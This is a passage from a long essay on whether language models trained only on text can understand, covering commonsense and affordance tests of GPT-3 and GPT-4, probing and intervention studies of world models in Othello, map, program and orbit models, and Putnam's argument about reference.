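In 2000, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson compared how people and text-based programs judged sentences about unusual uses of objects. *Embodied Language Grounding with 3D Visual Feature Representations* (2019) recounts that people easily accepted that a man used a newspaper to protect his face from the wind, and easily rejected the same sentence about a matchbox. Neither object is normally used to block wind, so there is no common phrase to recall. People seem to judge by the objects themselves. A person can lift a newspaper and cover their face with it, but a matchbox is too small. The programs of the time, which compared words by the contexts they appear in, could not distinguish the sensible sentences from the silly ones.

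Glenberg explained the human result with his indexical hypothesis, which *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling* (2018) sets out in three steps. First, the listener connects each phrase to a real object or a perceptual image of one. Second, she works out from the object or image what someone could do with it. Third, she uses the grammar of the sentence to check whether these possible actions fit together. On this account, A's correspondent would need something like an image of a stick to see that it can keep an animal at a distance. The 2018 paper accepts that text programs cannot take the first step, but it tries to approximate the other two by recording what people are described in sentences as doing with each object.

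Glenberg later tested newer models with Cameron Jones. They checked, for example, whether a model gave "Alice used a map to fan the flames" a higher probability than the same sentence with "rock" in place of "map". According to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a report on a workshop where they presented the work, BERT, a related model called RoBERTa, and GPT-3 all did poorly, though GPT-3 did best. In the version that Jones and colleagues published that year, only GPT-3's scores depended on whether the object would work, and they accounted for about a third of the effect this had on people's judgments.

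These three models were trained only on text, so their results bear directly on Bender and Koller's thesis. GPT-3's partial success suggests that it had learned from text something about what objects can do, beyond set phrases. This evidence is modest because a map is made of paper and people write about fanning a fire with paper. The two-thirds of the effect that GPT-3 missed fits Glenberg's view that people draw on something text does not supply, but it fits equally well with the view that a bigger model would capture the rest.

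Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a rougher set of tests in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157, many of them about improvised tools. Marcus and Davis rated 71 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the prompts to be hard and had discarded any that a game built on GPT-3 answered well.

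Individual answers in the series are more informative than the totals. GPT-3 wrote that stirring hot coffee with a pen was a bad idea because the pen started to melt, and that a cookie crumbled in lemonade. In one story, a diner with no spoon tried to scoop up soup with a plate. GPT-3 correctly wrote that the plate was too big, then added that a fork was too small. In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 wrote that the host cut the door in half with a table saw and removed the top half.

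GPT-3's most instructive answers continue four nearly identical stories. In each, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of something into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. With bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3's most probable continuation put the drinker in the hospital, and Marcus and Davis counted each of these as a success. With grape juice, the continuation was "You are now dead." The harmless ingredient should have changed the ending but did not. Only the grape juice story shows that the three successes probably owed little to any knowledge of bleach or lotion. GPT-3 may have continued a familiar pattern, since a character who sniffs a doubtful drink and swallows it anyway usually comes to harm.

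In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several tests of analogy, but did badly on a problem that psychologists had devised for young children. The task was to move gumballs from one bowl to a second bowl that was out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. GPT-3 proposed elaborate plans that could not have worked mechanically.

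MacGyver, a set of more than 1,600 problems that Yufei Tian and colleagues released the same year, also requires unusual uses of everyday objects. Some of the problems have no solution. People did well on familiar kinds of problem and worse on those that needed specialist knowledge. Language models, including GPT-4, attempted almost every problem but often suggested physically impossible steps. A system would fail in this way if it could recall many uses for each object but did not check whether they work together.

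All these models are now years out of date, so their scores don't show the limits of what language models can do. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that finds seven different claims behind the slogan, rates the claim that models only match brittle patterns as "Ill / Dead". It mainly cites models' expert-level reasoning in contest and research mathematics, and studies that found partly coherent representations inside some of them. The mathematics counts against the idea that models can only recall. It is weaker evidence that they can reason about using a stick against a bear, because a computer can check a proof or a numerical answer and reward the model for being right, but a plan for fighting a bear would have to be tested on a real one.

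### Puzzles with the details changed

The four cranberry stories test recall by changing one fact and watching the answer. In a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, two researchers did the same with a logic puzzle. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024), in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, used a puzzle that became popular online in 2015. Cheryl names ten possible dates for her birthday:

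- May 15, 16 or 19
- June 17 or 18
- July 14 or 16
- August 14, 15 or 17

Cheryl tells Albert the month of her birthday and Bernard the day. Albert says he does not know the birthday but is sure that Bernard does not either. Bernard says he now knows it, and Albert says that now he does too.

If the month were May or June, Albert could not be sure that Bernard didn't know the birthday, because the 19th and the 18th each appear only once and would have given Bernard the answer. That leaves July and August. Bernard can then know the date only if it is not the 14th, which appears in both months. Albert can then know it only if the month is July, because August still has two dates left. The birthday is July 16.

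GPT-4 solved the puzzle in all three fresh sessions and explained the solution in different words each time. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the names and replaced the months with October, January, April and December, but kept the days and the logic the same. The correct answer was now April 16. GPT-4's reasoning went wrong in all three new sessions. In two of them it mentioned May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. In the third it gave April 16 without a valid argument.

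With only six sessions, this could be luck. If the changes had made no difference, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance that the three sessions with sound reasoning were exactly the three that used the original version. But the stray references to May and June are hard to explain except by memory of the original. The equivalent in A's case would be a model that tells her to wave her sticks after she has said she has none. The test also shows that varied wording isn't evidence of reasoning, since GPT-4 paraphrased fluently when it was probably relying on a solution it had read. A test that graded only the final answer would have passed the session in which GPT-4 reached April 16 by luck.

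GPT-4 may have had a method that worked only when the names and dates were familiar, rather than just a memorized solution. People also reason better about familiar material.

Another way to test for recall is to ask the system to define a concept and then use it. In a 2025 paper on what they call Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues report that language models defined concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time. But after a correct definition, the models failed about 40 percent of the time to produce an example or edit one to fit. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Teachers can rely on definitions because a pupil who explains a rhyme scheme correctly can nearly always find a rhyme. If the same isn't true of models, a model that correctly explains what a spear is may still suggest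 making one from an unsuitable material, such as rope.

Repeating a question can also show that a correct answer is unreliable. The blog post *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (March 2022) quotes a test by the economist Gary Smith, who asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. GPT-3 answered that it was safe because spiral stairs curve outwards. On three more tries, it replied that it depended on whether he had a TV, that it was not safe, and that it was safe. Anyone who had seen only the "not safe" reply would have scored it as correct.

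### Patterns that carry meaning

The psychologist Gary Lupyan and Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas think it is a mistake to treat recall and pattern matching as alternatives to understanding. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), they replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in ordinary texts with random nonsense words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "but", and endings such as "-ing". They then asked language models to restore the originals.

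One text was a sports report published on the day of the test, so it couldn't have been in the training data of the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A football player's "88 receptions for 884 yards" became "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" in the nonsense version, and Gemini restored the phrase exactly. It also correctly stated that a team was offering the player a one-year deal for $12 million. But it got both teams wrong, and it wrote of "steady growth" where the report described years of "relative mediocrity", possibly because the nonsense word at that point was "scrowth".

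The other recent text was a post by someone in the Netherlands who had eaten smoked bacon and wanted to know whether it was safe raw. OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about whether MSG, a flavor enhancer, was safe to eat in the United States. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then restored one word, "Netherlands". o3's new version was close to the original, except that the meat was beef.

This differs from repeating a stored text, because none existed. Restoring one word changed most of the reconstruction in the right direction, whereas GPT-3 failed to make the right change when grape juice replaced the bleach. This is a good reason to accept the paper's main claim that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. A pattern may consist of particular words in a particular order, or it may be as abstract as "someone bought food, doubted that it was safe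 and looked for advice". A system that had enough abstract patterns and could combine them to suit the facts would be doing much of what people do when they understand a text.

But these are only two examples, chosen as illustrations ahead of a full study, and the errors matter for A. Getting the subject right but the point backwards is tolerable in a puzzle about football, whereas advice about bears with "run" in place of "don't run" is worse than no advice.

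### Why success by current systems does not settle the text-only question

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 learned from images as well as text, and both were also trained on feedback. Excellent advice to A from either model about an unfamiliar set of objects might be 8 times as likely if the model works its answers out as if it recalls them. The advice would be about equally likely whether the model learned what sponges are like from text or from photographs. The feedback training could also have included the bear request from the octopus thought experiment, because companies keep many of their users' questions and may pay people to write model answers to them.

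GPT-3 in 2020 met Bender and Koller's conditions but was weak, and the strong systems of 2026 mostly do not meet them, so neither provides a good test. Some developers publish base models trained only on text. Recent ones come closer to the conditions than chatbots do, but the web text they were trained on now includes a lot of writing by chatbots, some of them trained on images as well.

A bad answer is easier to interpret than a good one. If a model trained on text, images and feedback still suggests a rope spear, there is little reason to think it would have done better with text alone.

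The cleanest experiment would train two models of the same size on the same text from before 2022, add pictures for only one, and test both before any human grading. If the text-only model did as well on unfamiliar objects, pictures would not explain the other model's performance.

### A bear test that recall could not pass

The cranberry stories and the birthday puzzle suggest that the bear request would be a better test if it came in several versions that shared most of their words but needed different advice. No single remembered answer would then fit them all. Specifying the species would not be enough, because the park service has already published advice for each one, which a model could recall.

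Suppose A is standing on a shelf of loose, rattling stones. An old, lame, blind bear is 30 metres away, searching for her. In half of the versions the bear can hear but cannot smell, and in the other half it can smell but is deaf. A has either two dry sticks or two dry sponges.

| The bear can | A has | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hear but not smell | Sticks | Stand still, and throw a stick so that it clatters on the stones far from you. |
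| Hear but not smell | Sponges | Stand still and keep quiet. A sponge will land too softly to draw the bear away. |
| Smell but not hear | Sticks | Noise doesn't matter, so walk away, keeping the wind blowing from the bear towards you. |
| Smell but not hear | Sponges | Wipe the sweat off yourself with a sponge, throw it well to one side, then leave the other way, keeping the wind blowing from the bear towards you. |

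The usual tips fail here, because looking large does nothing to a blind bear and shouting helps a bear that can hear to find her. To get all four right, a system must combine the facts about the bear in the message with what sticks and sponges are like, and drop a plan when one fact changes. It may well remember that sponges soak up liquid and that sticks clatter, but people remember such things too. The test is whether the system can use them in a situation where nobody has used them before.

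A system should pass the set only if it gets all four versions right. If a system that understands gets each version right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will pass the set about 41 percent of the time. A system that gives the same advice for every version will never pass. Researchers should run many sets like this one, with several fresh sessions for each, and report every reply.

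Researchers could measure how well recall does instead of guessing a figure such as 0.1. A search program that returns the closest passages from the model's own training text would provide a baseline. Judges who know bears should grade the replies from the program, the model and ordinary people without knowing which is which. Where a plan depends on a physical fact, someone can test it, for example by throwing a stick and a sponge onto stones to compare the noise they make.

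For the results to be relevant to Bender and Koller's thesis, the researchers would have to use a text-only base model and present the request as a scene for it to continue, as Bender and Koller did with GPT-2. They would also have to keep the versions of the request off the web until testing was over. Later models can learn a set and its answers once they are public, so each new round would need a different bear and different things to throw.

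## Whether training on text builds an internal model of the things described

Two systems could both pass the test with the blind bear, the sticks and the sponges. One might represent what the bear can sense and what each object does, and work out its advice from that. The other might use unrelated rules that happen to cover every case the researchers thought of. Some further question would tell the two systems apart, but nobody knows in advance which question.

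*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how a program can make legal moves in a game without keeping track of it. The example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. Anyone who checked only whether its moves were legal would think it was keeping track of the game.

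Researchers can get past this problem by looking inside the language model, where they can inspect and change any number it computes.

### Reading a state out and changing it

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and anything the model has worked out about the text is somewhere in them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to find one piece of information there. To learn whether a model registers that a bear is close enough to hit with a stick, they could proceed like this:

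1. Write thousands of scenes and label each one "within reach" or "out of reach".
2. Run the scenes through the model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations for most of the scenes, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the probe on the remaining scenes.

If the probe does well, the information can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not have computed it. The activations might hold only a record of the words, and a powerful enough probe could learn to do the geometry itself. To guard against this, researchers often use a linear probe, which does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations. They also run the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. If it does equally well there, training did not contribute to the probe's success.

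The model may also never use the information. Similarly, someone's handwriting may reveal that she is left-handed, even though this doesn't affect her choice of words.

A second method, usually called an intervention, tests for use. Researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. In the simplest version, they take the activations x and add a list of numbers d that the probe associates with a different state:

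x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If d stands for "out of reach", the model should continue the scene as if the bear were too far away to hit, whatever the text says. The text is unchanged, so a matching change in the output shows that this information affects what the model writes. A large edit might also disrupt the model in some unrelated way, so careful studies compare it with random edits. Even if an edit succeeds, the model may have other ways of reaching the same answer. If either method fails, the information may still be there in a form the researchers did not try.

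### A board learned from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to a model of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color many times, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves requires keeping track of these changes.

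Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves. Each square was a token, and nothing indicated which squares were neighbors, what color a disc was, or that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it had not memorized the games, Li and colleagues trained another model on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

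They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, and about 25 percent of the time on an untrained network.

The researchers altered the model's activations so that the probe showed a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves. If the predictions had not changed, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. The results on these impossible boards are the strongest evidence, because the model could not have been trained on a game that passed through any of them.

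The first linear probes had error rates above 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had used the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they labelled discs "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", a linear probe was right up to 99.6 percent of the time. They could then change the model's representation of the board by addition, as in the formula above, with an average of 0.10 errors. So a probe for "stiff" and "flexible" might fail on a model that sorts sticks well by some other property.

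Othello-GPT's result extends to other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer model, which has little capacity to work through a game step by step. Finding the board with a probe therefore does not necessarily mean that a model reasons in an elaborate way, and the interventions are stronger evidence than the probes.

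A list of Othello moves is pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, yet the model trained on such lists built a working representation of the board. This result is consistent with their definition of meaning, because nothing connects the model's board to actual discs. But it contradicts the common assumption that a learner with only form can acquire nothing beyond surface statistics. Othello is an easy case, though, because the moves determine the whole board, whereas A's message leaves out nearly everything about her beach.

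### Places and dates in a large language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the locations of real places are represented inside Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They used the base versions, which had learned only from text. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the death years of historical figures and the release dates of songs, films and books.

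They measured success by R², which is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York, where most of the places are obscure. It was 0.84 for death years and 0.89 for release dates.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well even if the model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its training labels where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country, which would look like a map. To test this, they removed all the places in one country from the probe's training data, used the probe to predict their locations, and repeated this for other countries. Normally, the probe put about 7 percent of other places nearer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. With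 the country removed, this rose to 16 percent, where chance would give 50. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, and accept that membership of smaller or larger regions might still explain it.

They also found single neurons that responded to place or date. Setting a date neuron to different values changed the decade that a smaller Llama 2 model gave for the release of a song, a film and a book. When they switched off a location neuron, predictions of the climate codes of tropical towns were among those that worsened most. This suggests that the model uses location to work out other things, though a few neurons don't show how much of its geographical knowledge it uses this way.

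A place's coordinates are fixed facts, and encyclopedias print them. The nearest equivalent in the bear example is the fact that bears are heavy and fast. To advise A, a system must also represent where this bear is now and what will happen if she moves. Gurnee and Tegmark say their maps are only ingredients for a causal model of how the world changes.

### Programs for a robot on a grid

Programs describe change, and their meaning is exact. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each training text showed five pairs of grids, before and after, followed by a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. Their model learned only to predict the next token in 500,000 such texts. Given new pairs of grids,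 it wrote a correct program 92.4 percent of the time.

The training texts never showed where the robot was partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations as it generated each command, to predict the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The combined score was 63 percent for a linear probe, 79 percent for a small neural network and 82 percent for a slightly larger one.

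The higher scores may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model did. The activations may have held only a list of the commands so far, which the probe learned to carry out. Jin and Rinard devised a good test of this. They gave the commands new meanings, so that, for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They then worked out where the same programs would take the robot under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read those positions from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

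The small network's score fell from 79 to 67 percent, and the larger one's from 82 to 76. With a gentler change that only swapped left and right, the scores fell by about 2 points. So the activations fit the real meanings better. But a probe could score 67 percent on meanings that the model had no reason to represent, which suggests that much of the original 79 percent also came from the probe itself. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence about the model, and it is modest. The experiment also changed what the probes had to read, not the model's internal state, so the evidence that the model uses that state is indirect. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose together with the share of correct programs.

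Jin and Rinard's result counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could use unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's model had no such equipment, and it learned to use examples of inputs and outputs just by predicting text, as Michael had argued it would. The result does not show that Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment was wrong, because the thought experiment left out inputs and outputs, and Jin and Rinard's training text put five pairs of them before every program. A defender could also answer that the developers arranged the examples very helpfully, always in the same format and next to the right program, whereas code on the web is much messier.

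### Good directions from a poor map

Vafa and colleagues used their Connect 4 example to argue for harder tests, which they applied to models trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N NW E". One model learned from shortest routes, another from slight variations on shortest routes, and a third from random wandering. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal. On new trips, the first model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

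The harder tests rely on the fact that a traveler's possible next moves depend on where she is, not on how she got there. If two routes end at the same corner with the same destination ahead, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. If two routes end in different situations, the model should allow some continuations after one that it doesn't allow after the other, which they call distinction. The model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression and found 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished different situations.

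The practical consequences appeared when the researchers added detours. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, at random, with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the share of valid trips by the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 6 percent.

They found something similar when they gave large language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had complete clues. But when two sets of partial clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 on compression. In A's case, this would be like giving different advice when she describes the same beach in a different order.

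Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the wandering model's directions, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations, and could usually use a probe to identify which intersection came next after a given move. When they edited the model's position to another intersection, it chose the correct turn from there in 93 percent of 200 test scenes. It chose that turn in none of the scenes without the edit, and in 8 percent when they used random intersections.

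The model made errors because it sometimes lost track of which intersection it was at. It represents thousands of intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. Late in an unusually long trip, the signal for the current intersection can become so weak that the signal for another overwhelms it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success with detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. Strange output is therefore poor evidence that a model has no representation of its subject, and we can't infer what GPT-2 represented from its advice to punch the bear.

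The other two models do worse. The last column of this table gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the activations at least 90 percent of the time.

| Routes in the training text | Compression | Distinction | Intersections readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

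Some models trained on taxi routes give excellent directions despite having a poor internal map of the streets. The quality of the map depended mostly on whether the training routes were shortest routes or wandering ones. Shortest routes follow the same few patterns, so a model can predict them without learning the side streets. Web text about sticks is probably more like the wandering routes, since people mention sticks in all sorts of situations, but the analogy with taxis can't settle whether training on that text builds an internal model of sticks.

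### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts the paths of planets has discovered why they move that way. They trained a model on positions in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples in which the answer was the force on the planet. Newton's law gives this force as

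F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A system that already used this law should need few examples to learn to state the force. The model's forces were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned piecemeal heuristics that did not carry over to new tasks.

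The result shows less about world models in general than it may seem to, because a model trained to predict positions doesn't need to represent forces if the shapes of the orbits are enough. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits well by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them, and it would be odd to say that Kepler had no model of the solar system. Similarly, a hunter can know how to brace a spear without knowing any mechanics.

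Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, also blame the way the experiment presented space. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were close together. A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a model cannot calculate a planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to calculate the force. When they used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, their model learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

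The researchers already knew which law they were looking for when they chose these changes. A language model trained on ordinary text processes separate tokens and can draw on thousands of earlier ones, so it is closer to the setup in which the forces did not appear.

### Many local rules in place of one model

The street and orbit results could mean that a model holds many local rules, each based on part of the input and each working in some situations. For A's message, the rules might be: if there is a bear, advise against running; if there is a stick, suggest pointing it at the animal; if someone is in danger, keep the answer short. Together they would produce fairly good advice, but nothing in the system would represent whether this stick is long enough to keep this bear away.

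Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in Othello as well. In their 2025 study, models that learned new tasks from a few examples tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were different. In their 2024 study, an Othello model trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random games, did badly on tests of compression and distinction and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves.

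Even the random-game model seems to use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it often computed the legal moves before the layer where the complete board became readable. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a crude rule would often be enough. But when they edited the model's internal board in such positions, the predicted moves still changed to match, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model apparently used both the board and some shortcuts.

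That makes the choice between "one world model" and "a bag of rules" look too simple. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz argue that the evidence from inside language models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they only imitate patterns of language. They propose several tiers of understanding instead of a yes or no, and think models differ from people in using many different mechanisms in parallel. Such a mix of mechanisms fits the Othello results well, and it means that finding a good representation in a model does not show that the model used it to produce a particular answer.

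Grouping things by the actions they allow can even be useful. In the wandering taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. If the model confused two of them, its next turn was often legal anyway. A language model that represented an oar and a long stick similarly, because people can fend things off with either, might give good advice for the same reason.

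### Reach, stiffness and threat

The bear answer rests on a world model only if something in the system represents how far the stick reaches, whether it will bend, and how dangerous the bear is at that moment. The experiments on games, maps, programs and orbits did not test for these, but the same methods would work for them.

Researchers would need scenes that vary each property without naming it, because a probe can pick up the word "stiff" from the text, whereas the model has to infer stiffness from "a dry ash pole" or "a length of wet rope". They could train the probe on sticks and umbrellas and test it on oars and fishing rods, much as Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries. Then they would edit the model's internal state and look at several answers at once.

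| Property | How the scenes could vary it | What an edit should change | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A pole as long as a ski, or as long as a pencil | Whether A can hold the bear off with it | Whether it would burn |
| Stiffness | Dry ash, a green willow shoot, wet rope | Whether she can brace it as a spear or prop a door shut with it | How long it is |
| Threat | A charging bear, a caged bear, a stuffed bear | Whether she needs to defend herself at all | What kind of animal it is |

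Asking about several uses of the pole helps show whether the model represents its stiffness or only has a separate rule for each use. If editing the model's internal state to make the ash pole limp causes it to drop the spear plan but still recommend the pole for propping a door, the edit has changed a rule about spears, and the model has no general representation of the pole's stiffness. If both answers change and the model still describes the pole as the same length, a single representation of stiffness is the better explanation.

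Reach is harder to test than stiffness because it depends on a comparison. A spear is useful only if its point reaches the bear before the bear's claws reach A. Researchers would have to find the model's separate representations of the stick's length and the bear's reach, change one at a time, and check whether the advice switches when the bear's reach exceeds the stick's length.

A 2021 study cited by Jin and Rinard comes closer to this than the board games do. In it, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained existing language models further on descriptions of changing situations, then used probes to see whether the models kept track of the objects. Li and colleagues summarize its result as evidence that the state of the situation was at least weakly present in the models. That kind of information would help a model answer A's message, which describes a scene it has never encountered.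 But Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can form a representation from the text in front of them and then fail to use it when a task calls for it. A model might therefore register that A's stick is a length of wet rope and still tell her to use it as a spear.

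## Whether the link from words to things can be worked out from text

A language model could represent a stick's length and stiffness correctly, and use both in its advice to A, without anything connecting that representation to sticks. Externalists say the history of the words provides this connection. But a word can refer to sticks even if its user cannot tell what it refers to, so their answer leaves open whether a learner could work out what a word refers to from how words relate to one another.

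### Three words and three objects

Suppose O knows from the castaways' messages how "bear", "stick" and "rope" relate to each other. Suppose it also has a list of measurements of three unnamed objects on A's beach:

- Object 1 weighs 300 kilograms and is 2 metres long.
- Object 2 weighs 1 kilogram and is 1 metre long.
- Object 3 weighs 1 kilogram and is 5 metres long.

The words "bear", "stick" and "rope" can be matched one-to-one with three objects in six ways. If A writes that the bear, the stick and the rope are close together, O learns nothing about which matching is right, because closeness is symmetrical and the sentence is true under all six. "The rope is longer than the stick" and "The bear is heavier than the stick" rule out some matchings, because being longer or heavier is not symmetrical.

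| "bear" | "stick" | "rope" | Is the rope longer than the stick? | Is the bear heavier than the stick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |

The sentence about length removes three assignments, and the sentence about weight removes two of the remaining three. Only the correct one is left.

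The number of possible assignments depends on what O knows. If O knew only that the bear is the heaviest, two assignments would remain, because the stick and the rope could trade places. If the objects lay in a ring and O knew only which came next clockwise, three would remain, one for each rotation. In general, the number of remaining assignments is the number of ways to shuffle the objects without changing any of the relations. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and many kinds of relation, so perfect symmetries are probably rare, which makes it more plausible that what words stand for could be worked out from the relations among them.

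But here O had the measurements and already knew what "longer" and "heavier" mean, and the castaways' messages provide neither.

### Putnam's result

Without the meanings of "longer" and "heavier", O is back to six assignments. Take a wrong one, in which "bear" stands for object 2, "stick" for object 3 and "rope" for object 1. "The rope is longer than the stick" now seems false, since object 1 is shorter than object 3. But O could rescue the sentence by giving "longer than" a strange meaning too. Let π be the shuffle that takes each object to the one that has wrongly received its name. For every relation R, define a substitute R′:

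R′(π(a), π(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

If every relation word stands for its substitute, the same sentences are true as before. O cannot discover the mistake by reading more text, because it can reinterpret each new word in the same way.

Putnam showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that no structure, however rich, singles out the intended objects by itself. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence remains true in exactly the same possible situations.

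In the best-known reply, the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1984 that some interpretations are better than others because of how the world is. He held that words refer to natural kinds and relations where possible, and that being longer than something is a genuine relation, while R′ is put together arbitrarily. Putnam had already objected that any such rule is just more theory, and that its words can be reinterpreted like any others. Lewis answered that the rule applies whether or not anyone states it, because an interpretation either respects the real similarities among things or does not.

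Lewis has the stronger argument, but it is little help to a learner that has only text, because the constraint comes from outside the text. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows why wording cannot supply that constraint. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) uses a version in which a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed by then. "Bleen" swaps the two colors. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning a date, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", so which word looks natural depends on which words one starts with. A measuring tape doesn't have this problem, since it responds to length and not to R′.

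Putnam's result also applies to people, so it can't show that a text-only model is worse off than A unless something besides structure fixes what A's words refer to. Her ability to see and touch things is an obvious candidate.

### What a learner can get from assertions

A learner might find out only which expressions stand for the same thing, and not what that thing is. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies when this is possible. It starts from the argument over unit tests, in particular assertions, which state that two expressions have the same value in a given context. The Python code `x = 3; assert x == 3` contains an assertion, and the English sentence "This is the stick I threw yesterday" does a similar job.

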